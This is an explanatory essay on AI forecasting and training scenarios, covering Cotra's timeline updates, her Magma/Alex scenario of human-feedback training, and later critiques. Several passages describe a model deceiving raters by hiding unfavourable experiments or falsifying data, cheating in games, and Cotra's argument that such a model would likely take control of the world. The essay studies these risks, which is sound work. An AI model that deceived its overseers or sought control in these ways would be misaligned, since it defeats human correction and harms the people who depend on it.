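Cotra had changed her view of whether the ability was necessary. A company can train a coding model on public code, its own code and recordings of its engineers' keystrokes. Code also shows most of the reasoning that went into it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind its result. Machine learning also has a fairly well-defined set of things to try, such as small changes to a network's design or training, which a competent programmer can test by brute force. Cotra therefore thought that coding models trained on short tasks, doing work close to what they had practised, could greatly accelerate AI research. More efficient learners would probably come later, with the help of that research.

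The third reason was a new anchor called "GPT-N", for a language model scaled up to around the size of a brain. The old short range had a median horizon of 32 seconds, while a pure language model has a horizon of about one second. With the model size fixed, this cuts the computation by a factor of about 32. Cotra expected a company to follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, but thought this would need "many OOMs less data" (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) than the original training run. On this view, the later stages of training could have much longer horizons than pretraining and still add little to the total computation.

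Cotra didn't estimate how much of the ten-year change came from shorter horizons. They probably account for a large part, since the top three reasons on her list all lower the expected horizon, but the lower bar also reduces model size. Several reasons further down the list were unrelated to horizons. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, models had beaten forecasts on some benchmarks, and profitable AI products could attract more investment in research. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten.

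DeepMind's Chinchilla study, published in 2022, however, suggested that training a model of a given size would be more expensive than her method implied. Her 2020 formula assumed that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as much data, but the study found that the most efficient use of computation was to increase the data tenfold too.

Cotra acknowledged that the new numbers were rough. Readers of the update pointed out that she gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2026 but only 15% by 2030, which implied an odd lull in the late 2020s. She agreed that the 10% looked a bit high and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. She also warned that most of her friends believed in short timelines. For two years, people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, which is what most economists and machine-learning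 researchers would probably have said.

### Objections, and the view from 2026

One reader objected to the lower bar because they thought computing power, rather than human labour, already limited much of AI research, where new results often came from applying fairly simple methods at enormous scale. Automated programmers would still have to wait for the same computers, so they might speed up research much less than tenfold. Another reader accepted that brute-force testing would find improvements but doubted that small changes would lead to automated science. These objections matter more to the update than the details of the formula, because if automating AI research can't bring about the rest of the transformation, there is again reason to think that efficient learners are needed.

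Another question was whether enough text existed. One commenter compared an estimate of about 3.2 trillion publicly available tokens with the 22 trillion data points that, by the commenter's reading, the 2020 report's median model would need. Short horizons reduce the compute needed to process each data point but don't increase the supply of data. The commenter suggested audio, video and human feedback on diverse tasks as other sources of data.

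Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method in 2021 because he distrusted the biological comparisons and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky answered that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later forecasting models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, estimated the computation needed for training in the same way and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

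By 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander thought the 2020 median of 2050 was much too late, but he blamed a different part of the report. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed. She had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but the later figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, her forecast implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Cotra had said in the report that, of its main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

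Alexander thought the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changed the forecast. That is true of the average, but the horizon still matters to someone who has to choose one. Shortening the horizon from 8.8 hours to one second cuts the computation by a factor of about 32,000. If effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year, it would take about eight years to make up that difference, and at 10.7-fold it would take more than four.

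Astral Codex Ten also ruled out the "seconds" anchor, arguing that AI systems could already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses the measured task time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a trained model can complete, with Cotra's effective horizon, which is the amount of experience needed during training to tell whether a small change helped. A model that learns mostly from one-second samples and then completes a day's programming would support the short-horizon hypothesis.

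## July 2022: the recipe step by step

Cotra's August 2022 forecast assumed that a company would follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. A month earlier, Cotra had described the whole training process in a story about an imaginary AI company, Magma, and its model, Alex.

### Magma and Alex

Magma wants Alex to advance science on its own, in fields such as chip design, biotechnology, energy, robotics and machine learning. By the end of its training, Alex should be able to do everything a scientist can from a desk with an ordinary computer. That includes looking things up, answering email, joining calls, designing parts in engineering software, writing code and training other machine-learning models. Alex can't physically handle lab equipment, though Magma might later let it operate machinery remotely.

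For simplicity, Cotra described Alex as using a computer the way a person does, with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. She expected a real system to have several input and output channels, in formats better suited to machines. But the simplification makes it easy to see how one model could practise such different tasks. Alex sees a chess website, a spreadsheet or a half-written program on the screen, and works on each with the same keyboard and mouse.

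The story simplifies other things too. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run. During this "lab" phase, Alex stays on Magma's servers, where it can read downloaded parts of the internet. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, which can act on the outside world. Each copy starts as a general scientist and may specialise later. Before deployment, AI hasn't sped up research or economic growth very much.

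Cotra often imagined this scenario taking place in the late 2020s, but she expected reality to be less tidy. She thought companies would probably train and improve large models continuously for many years, with no real distinction between using one model and training the next. By the time of transformative AI, the leading systems would have learned a great deal from the work their predecessors had done for customers. It would therefore be unfair to score the scenario's single training run and clean break between lab and deployment as predictions.

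### Prediction, then imitation, then reward

Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in many different datasets, including text and video. The language models of 2022 were trained the same way, but Alex is more powerful and its data are more varied and difficult. Cotra expected both differences to make Alex more adaptable.

Next, Alex learns to imitate people using computers, until it uses a computer at least roughly as a human would. Random keystrokes would produce almost nothing for reinforcement learning to reward. Five random presses on a 50-key keyboard have about a one in 300 million chance of producing a given five-letter command, and a research task may need thousands of commands.

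Reinforcement learning is the last stage, though Cotra allowed for other preparatory stages before it. Alex trains on a very large number of episodes, which Magma's engineers arrange into a curriculum. They choose tasks from many fields that require different skills and knowledge, to prepare Alex for the unfamiliar problems that scientists and engineers face all the time.

Cotra wanted so much variety because of a difference she saw between the game-playing systems and the language models of the time. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had played far more games than any person could, and she thought they had arguably memorised many move sequences and small tactics. Language models had trained on many genres of text and could respond fairly sensibly to instructions that were not in their training data. She expected a wide range of hard tasks to have a similar effect in reinforcement learning, because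 broadly useful skills would work better than a separate trick for each task. However, her evidence came from pretraining, and she extended it to reinforcement learning by analogy.

She also expected the engineers to include tasks that specifically reward long-range planning and unconventional solutions, because Magma would want a model that could do more than follow familiar routines.

### Five tasks and their rewards

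Cotra gave five examples of what the curriculum might contain. Sorted by where the reward comes from, they look like this:

| Task | Raters' judgments | Automatic measures | Results in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics puzzles, such as problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad | How close the answer is to being correct | How quickly Alex produces it | None |
| Chess, StarCraft, Go, poker and other games | Whether the play looks sensible or intelligent to experts | Score, or probability of winning | None |
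| Writing software | Bugs that reviewers find; style and good practice | How efficiently the code runs; bugs that a compiler or interpreter catches | None |
| Answering questions on many topics | Whether the answer seems truthful and helpful; a penalty if it seems false, overconfident or unhelpful | None | None |
| Advice on business decisions and new products | How reasonable and promising the ideas sound; a penalty for illegal or immoral plans | None | How well things go when people act on the advice |

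Every row includes human raters, even the one for mathematics. An Olympiad solution is usually a proof in ordinary language, so Magma needs somebody to read it. The automatic part of the reward is for speed, which Cotra interpreted broadly. Magma might count the time taken, the computation used, the amount of human help or the number of lines in the proof.

Cotra gave raters a role even in games, which already produce a score. Magma might deliberately give Alex a chance to cheat without its opponent noticing, and then reward a win by cheating much less than an honest loss. An honest win might earn 10 points, an honest loss 0 and a dishonest win −10. The game engine alone would score both wins the same. Magma can correct this because its engineers planted the opportunity and know where to check for cheating. It would be harder to penalise a form of cheating that only Alex had discovered.

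Business advice is the only example in which events outside the training process affect the reward. If Magma launches a product that Alex proposed, the company may wait months for useful sales figures. Cotra didn't explain how training would handle the delay. A rater can give an opinion the same day, which shortens the wait in the way her 2020 report had suggested, but the opinion may be wrong.

After deployment, Alex's rewards depend more on real-world results. Magma continues to train Alex on the research that copies of Alex do, and can base rewards on the efficiency of the chips they design, the performance of the models they train or the money they earn each day. If Alex proposes a scientific hypothesis, the reward may depend on whether experiments support it.

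The recipe includes many measurements, but Cotra chose the name "human feedback" because human judgments were both central to the training and more disputed than automatic rewards, as she explains in her first footnote. She thought adding human feedback was better than relying on automatic signals alone, but she still considered the default version highly dangerous.

The name therefore reflects both the argument she wanted to have and the training she expected. She didn't estimate what share of the rewards would come from people, but she listed training with "100% automated reward signals" as a different route to transformative AI, so her recipe had to include some human feedback.

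### Remembering millions of timesteps

A scientific investigation takes much longer than answering a question, which may take a minute or two. In the *Appendices*, Cotra considered tasks that might last "many millions of timesteps". Ten million timesteps is 500 times as many as OpenAI Five went through in a typical game. If Alex took ten timesteps a second, they would last about 12 days without a break.

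Alex would have to remember what it had done, and the networks of 2022 were poor at this over long periods. Most leading language models were transformers, which can only use a limited stretch of recent input. At ten screens a second, a window of 10,000 screens covers about 17 minutes. Cotra described Alex as a recurrent network because that is easier to picture. A recurrent network passes a set of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each timestep to the next, a little like a train of thought. It has no fixed cut-off, but it still tends to lose information over long periods.

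Her proposed solution, which drew on a suggestion by the machine-learning researcher Jonathan Uesato, was to add a database for long-term memories. A "memory" could be a copy of some of the numbers inside Alex at a particular moment. At every timestep, Alex takes in:

- the current screen;
- its hidden state from the previous timestep;
- any memories it has retrieved from the database.

It then produces:

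- an action, such as a keystroke;
- a request to store something in the database, and another to fetch something from it;
- a prediction of what it will observe next;
- a prediction of the final reward for the episode.

The two predictions are extra training tasks. Predicting the next observation helps Alex learn how a computer responds to its actions. Cotra thought this prediction would more likely resemble a short description of the next screen than a list of its pixels. Predicting the final reward helps Alex connect a decision with consequences that may be days away.

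The database is empty at the start of every episode. Cotra compared this to the birth of a new clone, which has inherited tendencies but no experience of its own. The inherited part is Alex's parameters, so Alex keeps what it learned in earlier episodes only to the extent that training has changed those parameters.

Alex can also keep notes on the computer by writing in a document, adding to a task list or setting a calendar reminder, as a person would. Magma doesn't have to build anything for this, because training will reinforce note-taking if it leads to a higher final reward.

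Cotra thought this exact design was highly unlikely to be right. She was more confident that a transformative model would need some way to process sequences, reliable memory over long periods, and flexible inputs and outputs. She added that a better architecture or many small improvements might also solve the memory problem, or that Magma might get around it by cutting long episodes into shorter chunks.

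### One research episode

Cotra's example of a very long episode is an investigation that begins with an odd phenomenon and ends with a paper. For instance, Magma might have a small image-recognition network whose accuracy drops sharply partway through training and then recovers, and ask Alex to find out why. Alex can do the whole investigation on a computer, so it can take place in the lab phase.

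1. The first observation is a screen with the assignment and a folder of training records. The memory database is empty. Alex opens the folder.
2. It plots the network's accuracy and finds that the drop always begins at about the 400,000th photo. It writes this in a notes file.
3. It comes up with two hypotheses. Some of the photos near that point may have the wrong labels, or the training program may be changing the network too much at each update.
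4. It trains the network twice more, once with the photos shuffled and once with smaller updates. Each run takes a day. If Alex has nothing else to do, it will choose the "do nothing" action about 860,000 times while it waits.
5. The results arrive long after its hidden state has lost track of the details, so it consults its notes and memories. The drop has disappeared with the photos shuffled but remains with smaller updates, which points to the labels.
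6. It opens the photos near number 400,000 and finds a long run of wrong labels. It concludes that these caused the drop.
7. It writes a paper and submits it. Raters give the paper 7 points for its reasoning and clarity. A program retrains the network with corrected labels, finds no drop and adds 3 points. The episode ends with a final reward of 10.

Every reward before the last is zero, so the discount factor has to be extremely close to 1. OpenAI Five used about 0.9996 for a six-minute horizon, but at that value a reward ten million timesteps away would have practically no effect. For the final reward to count half as much at the first timestep as at the end, Magma would need a discount factor of about 0.99999993.

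Even then, a single score of 10 doesn't show which of the ten million actions were useful. Training reinforces all of them together, even though opening the photos was essential and some of the plots may have been a waste of time. Magma would need many episodes to separate the good decisions from the rest. Alex's running prediction of the final reward could help. If the prediction rises from 4 to 9 when the wrong labels appear on the screen, opening the photos was probably a good decision.

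The final reward also depends on what the raters can see. If Alex had run 30 experiments and reported only the two that supported its explanation, somebody who read only the paper might not have noticed. Ngo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model rewarded for new scientific findings manipulates its results or falsifies data. The retraining test protects against a wrong explanation of this drop, but many scientific claims can't be tested so quickly.

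Magma could instead divide the investigation into chunks and reward each one separately. One chunk might end with the list of hypotheses, another with the experimental results. Alex would get feedback much sooner, but someone would have to judge the hypotheses before the experiments had shown which was right. And if a careless note in one chunk ruined the next, the reward for the earlier chunk wouldn't reflect the damage. Cotra left open how to divide the work. In a footnote to the *Appendices*, she wrote that shorter chunks might also reduce the risk of training a model that seeks power.

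### What made it a baseline

Cotra called the plainest version of the recipe *baseline HFDT* because developers had already used each of its training techniques on a leading system, as the work from 2017 to early 2022 shows. Alex differs from those systems in the variety and difficulty of its tasks, the scale and quality of its data, and the size and architecture of its network.

She therefore thought a team could begin at once if it had an untrained network of the right size and architecture, enough computation to run it for a very long time, and the money to pay a huge number of people to create and judge tasks. The project would be enormous, but the team wouldn't have to learn any fundamentally new technique.

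This claim is weaker than it sounds because it assumes the team already has the right architecture. Cotra's sketch of Alex's memory still needed work on several technical details, and she didn't know which solution would succeed. A company could have started training on short tasks in 2022, but to train on episodes of ten million timesteps, it would first have had to solve the memory problem or find a good way to divide the work.

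Baseline HFDT rewards a model for its actions and their outcomes, so Cotra excluded feedback on the model's internal computation. For example, researchers might learn to read a model's internal "thoughts" and reward honest ones, or they might penalise a model for taking a long time to answer, on the theory that inventing a lie takes longer than telling the truth. Nobody had successfully trained a leading model with either method.

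She excluded advanced methods for helping people supervise models that know more than they do. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges the argument. In *iterated amplification*, people break a hard question into easier ones and use AI assistance to answer them. In *recursive reward modelling*, people use AI systems they have already trained to help them evaluate the next one.

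Cotra acknowledged that the boundary is blurred here. WebGPT already let people ask an AI questions, and she expected even the baseline to include simple kinds of AI assistance. She called a version "advanced" if it reliably kept supervision level with the model's abilities, so that the model couldn't find ways to deceive its supervisors. There was no strong evidence that anyone could build one. Her boundary therefore depends partly on how well a method works. A company that gives its raters an AI assistant may still be following the baseline, especially if the model in training can fool both the raters and the assistant.

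In the *Appendices*, Cotra included some simpler safety measures in the baseline, such as better-informed raters, more varied training and penalties for misbehaviour in specially designed tests. She excluded more ambitious ideas, such as having Magma train several different kinds of model to keep one another in check, or telling raters to reward honest procedures even when the results were poor. She thought such measures might make training safer, but she wanted to examine what would happen if companies took the easiest route.

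Cotra also mentioned approaches that differ even more from this recipe, including fully automatic rewards, a large collection of small specialised models that engineers connect by hand, and a transformative AI that people program directly instead of training.

### Three assumptions

Cotra built the story on three named assumptions:

- **Racing forward.** AI companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can. They don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity if they were so inclined. Magma wouldn't be content with a model that merely imitated people or excelled in one narrow field.
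- **HFDT scales far.** If companies use HFDT to train larger models on more and harder tasks, they eventually get models that can advance science and technology on their own, and that can go on improving beyond that point. The size of the model and the nature of its tasks have to change, but the overall training strategy doesn't.
- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

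"Naive" doesn't mean Magma is careless in general. If Alex gives deceptive answers to some questions, researchers write more questions that tempt it to deceive, penalise the deceptive answers and train it again. Then they test it on questions they had set aside and keep monitoring its behaviour. Cotra said companies already improved their commercial products in broadly this way, and she expected it to remove the bad behaviour that people could understand and test for.

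She assumed racing forward and naive safety effort to establish what would happen without special precautions, rather than because she believed them. People could then discuss which precautions would help. She did fear that competition might make the racing assumption true, and that the least cautious companies might then make the safety assumption true in practice.

Cotra thought "HFDT scales far" was plausible enough to examine closely, but she said she wouldn't defend it in the essay, which explains in detail how the recipe would work and hardly argues that it would succeed. A footnote lists some ways it could fail. The necessary model might be too large for anyone to afford soon, developers might be unable to create tasks that were hard and varied enough, or training might have trouble finding a good network. She reported that a growing number of executives and researchers at AI companies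 thought something like HFDT could work soon, but this is only evidence of what people in the industry believed.

Cotra described the recipe to argue that following it would be dangerous. Raters make systematic mistakes, so a capable model that understood its own training would sometimes get more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. Ordinary safety training would remove only the tricks that people noticed. After deployment, as millions of copies of the model transformed the world faster than people could follow, taking control would become its best way to secure high rewards, or to pursue most other goals it might have acquired. Cotra concluded that if all three assumptions held, an AI takeover was more likely than not.

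### The version by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann based their assumed training process on Cotra's. In an early version of their paper, they outlined it without specifying in that passage who or what would supply the rewards. In the version they published at a machine-learning conference in 2024, they assume a reward function learned from human feedback. They name ChatGPT as one source of the techniques, along with DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow and ACT-1, a system the start-up Adept built to operate software.

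The main text of the 2024 version gives human feedback an even larger role than Cotra did. An endnote also allows "potentially hard-coded reward functions", which is closer to Cotra's recipe. But neither includes a separate stage of imitating people using computers, which Cotra used to get Alex past pressing keys at random.

The endnote also describes the network more precisely. A single network has three *heads*, which are output sections that share the rest of the network:

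- The prediction head learns from large amounts of text and other data to predict the next observation.
- The actor head chooses what to do.
- The critic head estimates how much reward is still to come.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, known as *actor-critic*, the critic's estimates help to train the actor. A common way to do this is to calculate

advantage = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward for the latest action, γ is the discount factor, and V(now) and V(next) are the critic's estimates before and after the action. Take the moment when Alex opens the wrongly labelled photos. It receives no immediate reward, but suppose the estimate rises from 4 to 9. With γ very close to 1, the advantage is 0 + 9 − 4, or about 5. Training makes that action more likely straight away, without waiting for the paper. If the estimate had fallen from 4 to 3, the advantage would have been about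 −1 and the action would have become less likely.

The critic learns too, by comparing its estimates with the rewards that arrive later. If raters regularly overvalue papers with impressive graphs, the critic will learn to predict high rewards for those papers, and the actor will learn the same mistake from the critic. Cotra's Alex makes similar predictions of the next observation and the final reward, but Cotra described them as aids to learning and didn't commit to a particular algorithm.

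Ngo and colleagues also assume that the training is *model-free*, meaning the system doesn't rely on a separate simulation of the world to work out the consequences of its actions. They do this to keep the analysis simple, and expect much the same conclusions to hold for systems that do plan with such a simulation.

The two accounts differ most clearly on when training ends. Magma keeps training Alex on the work of Alex's deployed copies. In Ngo and colleagues' account, training continues until the actor is better than people at most of the tasks, and they assume that it eventually stops. They point out that developers commonly stop training a model before they release it, and that a model would still face unfamiliar situations if training continued, because the world and the model both keep changing. They also cite an experiment in which an agent that was still learning cut down every tree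 before it learned to leave some standing so that more could grow.

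## 2022 and 2023: why forecasters started from this recipe, and who disagreed

It is easy to read Cotra's essay as a prediction that human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) would produce transformative AI. She claimed less than that. Three statements about HFDT sound alike:

- It was the most straightforward path to transformative AI.
- It was the likeliest path if transformative AI came soon.
- It was the likeliest path overall.

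Cotra held that HFDT was the most straightforward path and, somewhat more cautiously, that it was the most likely one if transformative AI came soon. She called it "a salient guess" for how a company might do the training in the next few years, as long as no "unknown unknowns" emerged and researchers saw no reason to try something much harder. She added that the sooner transformative AI arrived, the more likely it was to arrive in roughly this way. But she never said that HFDT was the most likely path overall, and she wrote that the story of Magma and Alex was "not my mainline picture".

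A path can be the likeliest in the near term without being the likeliest overall. Take a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. If it does, the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that it comes from HFDT and a 10% chance that it comes from some method nobody has invented yet. If it takes longer, those chances are 20% and 50%. Overall,

HFDT: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

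Uninvented method: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

These numbers are only for illustration, and Cotra published no such breakdown. But someone with these views could sensibly write an essay about HFDT and still think that transformative AI will probably be trained some other way.

### The picture Cotra thought likelier

Cotra opened the essay by saying that transformative AI could plausibly arrive in 15 to 30 years, later than in her story. She put the chance of it arriving within ten years at more than 5%, which she considered high enough to take seriously.

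She thought a messier scenario was more likely, in which training is continuous, models are more specialised, and AI improves more slowly. In this scenario, somewhat weaker predecessors of Alex have already automated parts of research, so science is moving fast before anything as capable as Alex exists. Other models may also be almost as capable as Alex and could help people supervise it.

None of this removes raters, rewards or a wide range of tasks. Cotra suggested in a footnote that a company might train specialised models by giving each a different mixture of the same tasks. Her disclaimer therefore applies mainly to the giant training run, the single scientist model and its sudden arrival, and much less to the training method. She left open how likely that method was in the long run.

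She had other reasons to use the simpler scenario. It was easier to explain, and she thought her argument about takeover would carry over to messier versions. She had also spoken to at least a few machine-learning researchers who thought this scenario much more likely than she did, yet were much less worried about it. If she could persuade them that it was dangerous on their own assumptions, the discussion would move forward. She chose the scenario partly to establish common ground, so it is weaker evidence of her forecast than it might seem.

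### The case for starting there

Developers had already used each of HFDT's training techniques on a leading system, so a forecaster who started from HFDT didn't have to guess what new techniques somebody would invent. That made the scenario easy to describe in detail, but not necessarily likely. To argue that it was likely, Cotra needed some reason to think that companies would take the straightforward route.

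Cotra argued that even if researchers got a safer method such as debate working, it might need more computation or data than HFDT, because it could be much easier for a model to acquire knowledge than to justify it to a human. Companies would then be under pressure to cut corners and use something closer to HFDT. This is a decent argument that HFDT would beat a safer method that needed more computation or data, but it doesn't apply to a new method that worked better and needed less of both.

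Cotra also pointed out that several major AI companies were already trying to scale up models trained with something like baseline HFDT. OpenAI, for example, had trained InstructGPT on its customers' requests. This is good evidence of the direction the companies were heading in, but weaker evidence that they would reach transformative AI, because no published system had yet combined human feedback, many kinds of task and long episodes.

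The history of human feedback supports the claim that a shorter timeline leaves less room for alternatives. Christiano and colleagues published their experiment with pairs of video clips in 2017, and OpenAI didn't turn the idea into a general instruction-following model until 2022. A technique invented in 2022 that took equally long would have been ready in 2027, which is rather late for someone imagining transformative AI in the late 2020s.

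However, if transformative AI arrived surprisingly early, one explanation could be a surprising discovery. An early date therefore makes slow-maturing alternatives less likely, but may make a sudden breakthrough more likely. Cotra sets this possibility aside in her proviso about unknown unknowns, without estimating how likely it is.

Finally, she said she had the impression from informal conversations that many machine-learning researchers would bet on something like HFDT working broadly as she described. She didn't report how many people she had asked, how she had chosen them or what odds they would have accepted, so it is hard to give her impression much weight.

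### Karnofsky's nearcasting

Later in 2022, Karnofsky made HFDT a working premise for a series of essays on AI strategy. He was trying to work out what to do when nobody could predict with much confidence how AI would develop, and an action that would help in one scenario could do harm in another. Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

Karnofsky called his answer *nearcasting*. A nearcaster tries to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's, for instance because companies develop it soon with the methods they already use. He took the name from "nowcasting", which election models do when they estimate who would win if the vote took place today. He compared the approach to asking where a ship is pointing now, which is easier than asking where it will end up.

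He assumed the following about Magma, the imaginary company from Cotra's essay:

- Its leaders have good reason to think they can develop something like PASTA, AI that automates scientific and technological progress, within about a year.
- The way to get there is HFDT.
- Magma can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe system first.
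- Other changes from the world of 2022 are fairly small. AI has many new commercial uses, but economic growth is still below 30% a year.

Karnofsky pointed out that these assumptions imply an extremely fast transition from a fairly ordinary world to a radically different one. He expected the real transition to be more gradual, and considered this a key difference between his scenario and reality.

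He hoped that a nearcast would be a useful starting point, since people could work out what to do in the simple case and then ask how the real future might differ. He also thought that worlds in which AI arrived soon deserved extra attention because they would leave the least time to react. And if people repeated the exercise every few years, they could see how their conclusions changed and perhaps learn from that. None of these benefits requires HFDT to be the most probable path, though the exercise will be less useful if transformative AI is developed in a way it didn't consider.

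Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" with hindsight, and he admitted that careful work in the natural sciences deserved far more trust. One reader thought the name "nearcast" claimed too much, because nowcasting has a track record and decent feedback, while nobody could check a nearcast of transformative AI in the same way. The reader suggested calling the method "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead.

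The premise shaped the plans that followed. Karnofsky's main suggestions for how Magma might align its AI included making the rewards more accurate, so that they matched what the supervisors would want on reflection. He also suggested testing the AI in unfamiliar situations and training it to do better there, examining its internal workings, and using some AI systems to check others. Improving supervisors' judgment is an obvious goal if their judgments supply much of the reward, whereas Magma would have to worry more about programming errors if a program supplied all of it.

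Karnofsky also simplified the recipe, describing HFDT, "to oversimplify", as giving an AI a thumbs up when people approved of what it had done and a thumbs down when they didn't. This explanation is useful, but it leaves out the game scores, test results and profits that Cotra had included. A reader who saw only this description would probably think HFDT relied on human approval alone.

His adoption of the premise adds little independent support for it, because he based the alignment plans heavily on conversations with Cotra, Christiano and Carl Shulman, three of the people behind the original argument. Two writers who extended his plans at length started from the same training method and the same imaginary company, Magma, but still disagreed about its chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI. One put it at 25% and the other at 56%. They listed how likely the nearcast's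 assumptions were as a question for further research. They also warned that individual stories of this kind were unlikely to match reality and that people would take them too seriously.

### Christiano on why RLHF was coming anyway

In January 2023, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Christiano defended his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some people concerned about AI safety thought he had done harm by making AI more useful and speeding up its development. He argued in part that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". More people would have had a reason to try it as models improved, he said, and it was unrealistic to hope nobody would think of it.

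This supports one part of the case for HFDT, that companies would train powerful models on human judgments. Christiano had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible alignment strategies relied on such training. People, perhaps with help from AI, would rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and training would favour the highly rated actions. But because consequences are hard to judge, he expected simple versions to run into trouble and thought they might prove completely unworkable. He didn't know whether the problems would become fatal to the approach before or after AI had transformed society.

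He was unimpressed by the commercial value of RLHF at that point. He wrote that imitation training worked nearly as well and that developers could fix many obvious problems with other tricks. A commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, because they thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment.

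Christiano replied that he had seen direct comparisons between an OpenAI model trained by imitation and a later one trained with RLHF, and that the difference was real but modest. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational format and how easily the public could use it. He also said people had failed to notice how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

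The commenter doubted that RLHF was so inevitable, because no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own system for it, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. This seems to overlook DeepMind, which had run the 2017 experiments jointly with OpenAI and had trained its dialogue system Sparrow on human judgments in 2022. Still, Christiano had a stake in the answer. If others would soon have adopted RLHF without him, he could hardly have changed the course of AI very much. (His own "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.)

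Even if Christiano was right about adoption, RLHF could become universal and still contribute little to a model's abilities. The HFDT forecast also depends on training by reward turning a good predictor and imitator into something that can do research by itself, and his comparison of two instruction-following models doesn't strongly support that.

### Other paths that people considered

Cotra herself mentioned several alternatives to this recipe. The one closest to her own expectations was a collection of specialised systems, and she cited the version that the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler called Comprehensive AI Services. In Drexler's vision, an economy of AI systems can carry out ambitious plans even though no single model plans well outside a narrow field. For example, one model might propose drug molecules, another schedule laboratory work and a third check the statistics.

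Cotra expected HFDT to produce a single model that could plan competently across about as wide a range of subjects as people can, rather than several specialists. She believed that researchers who were optimistic about the method expected the same. A company that linked narrow models together by hand would have to decide how to divide the work, which could be hard in original research, where the next step often depends on an unexpected result.

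Another option was to use only automatic rewards. This would avoid the expense and mistakes of human raters, but somebody would have to write a program that could recognise good work. Cotra thought that people could ask an AI for proofs and demonstrations in mathematics and physics, where these are unusually easy to obtain and decisive. She expected that people would have to weigh softer evidence in policy, economics and parts of biology. A company that wanted one model to work in all these fields would therefore have reason to keep human judges.

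Some safety researchers preferred to avoid reinforcement learning altogether and hoped to get useful work by prompting models trained only to predict or imitate. They claimed this would be safer. Christiano thought that was probably false for equally useful models, but he was uncertain and wanted experiments. The approach also has a weakness as a forecast, because a model that only imitates scientists may struggle to outperform them, and Cotra assumed that companies would want to go further.

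The alternative that produced the sharpest disagreement was that none of the existing methods would be enough, because something important was still missing.

### An objection from Cambridge

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Cotra's essay also appeared, a doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge put the chance of baseline HFDT leading to PASTA at "approximately 0". The student did not doubt that HFDT could automate parts of science, such as drafting papers or running a laboratory robot under controlled conditions. But that would produce a research assistant that might make some work more efficient, as DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold had, whereas PASTA has to complete the whole cycle of research without waiting for a person.

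To show where the difficulty lay, the student went through ten steps of that cycle, adapted from Karnofsky's description, and picked out five that seemed to need major breakthroughs:

| Step in research | Needs a major breakthrough, according to the student |
|---|---|
| Read research papers | No |
| Identify gaps and open problems | No |
| Choose a problem | No |
| Generate hypotheses | Yes |
| Think of experiments to test them | Yes |
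| Judge the experiments and select some | Yes |
| Carry out the experiments | No |
| Select a hypothesis based on the results | Yes |
| Write a paper | No |
| Judge how good the paper is | Yes |

The student suspected that the difficult steps were "general-intelligence-complete", meaning that any system able to do them would need roughly human-level general intelligence. People also find it hard to give good feedback on these steps, rewards are rare, and an episode may last an extremely long time. RLHF had so far worked well in tightly constrained settings, where episodes were fairly short and feedback was frequent and accurate. The student cited research on a method called ReQueST as evidence that performance dropped considerably when feedback became sparse.

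These difficulties make one another worse. Suppose Alex produces one good paper per 1,000 attempts, each attempt takes 12 days, and a specialist needs four hours to judge the result. On average, Magma would have to run Alex for about 33 years to get one good paper. It could run 1,000 copies at once and finish in 12 days, but specialists would still spend 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, reading mostly bad papers. If they wrongly approved 1% of the bad papers, they would reward about ten bad papers for every good one.

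But the student's argument depends on the success rate at the start of reinforcement learning, and the student said little about the earlier stages of training. Cotra included pretraining and imitation so that reinforcement learning would have some successes to build on. If one attempt in five succeeded, the specialists would need only 20 hours per good paper and, with the same error rate, would approve about 25 good papers for every bad one.

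OpenAI Five, an earlier game-playing system, is also partial evidence against the objection. It learned from games of about 20,000 steps, so reinforcement learning could already cope with fairly long episodes. However, it had a computer-calculated score and frequent smaller rewards, and it could play the same game over and over. The student was right that nobody had shown anything similar would work for original research.

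### Replies, and the case of mathematics

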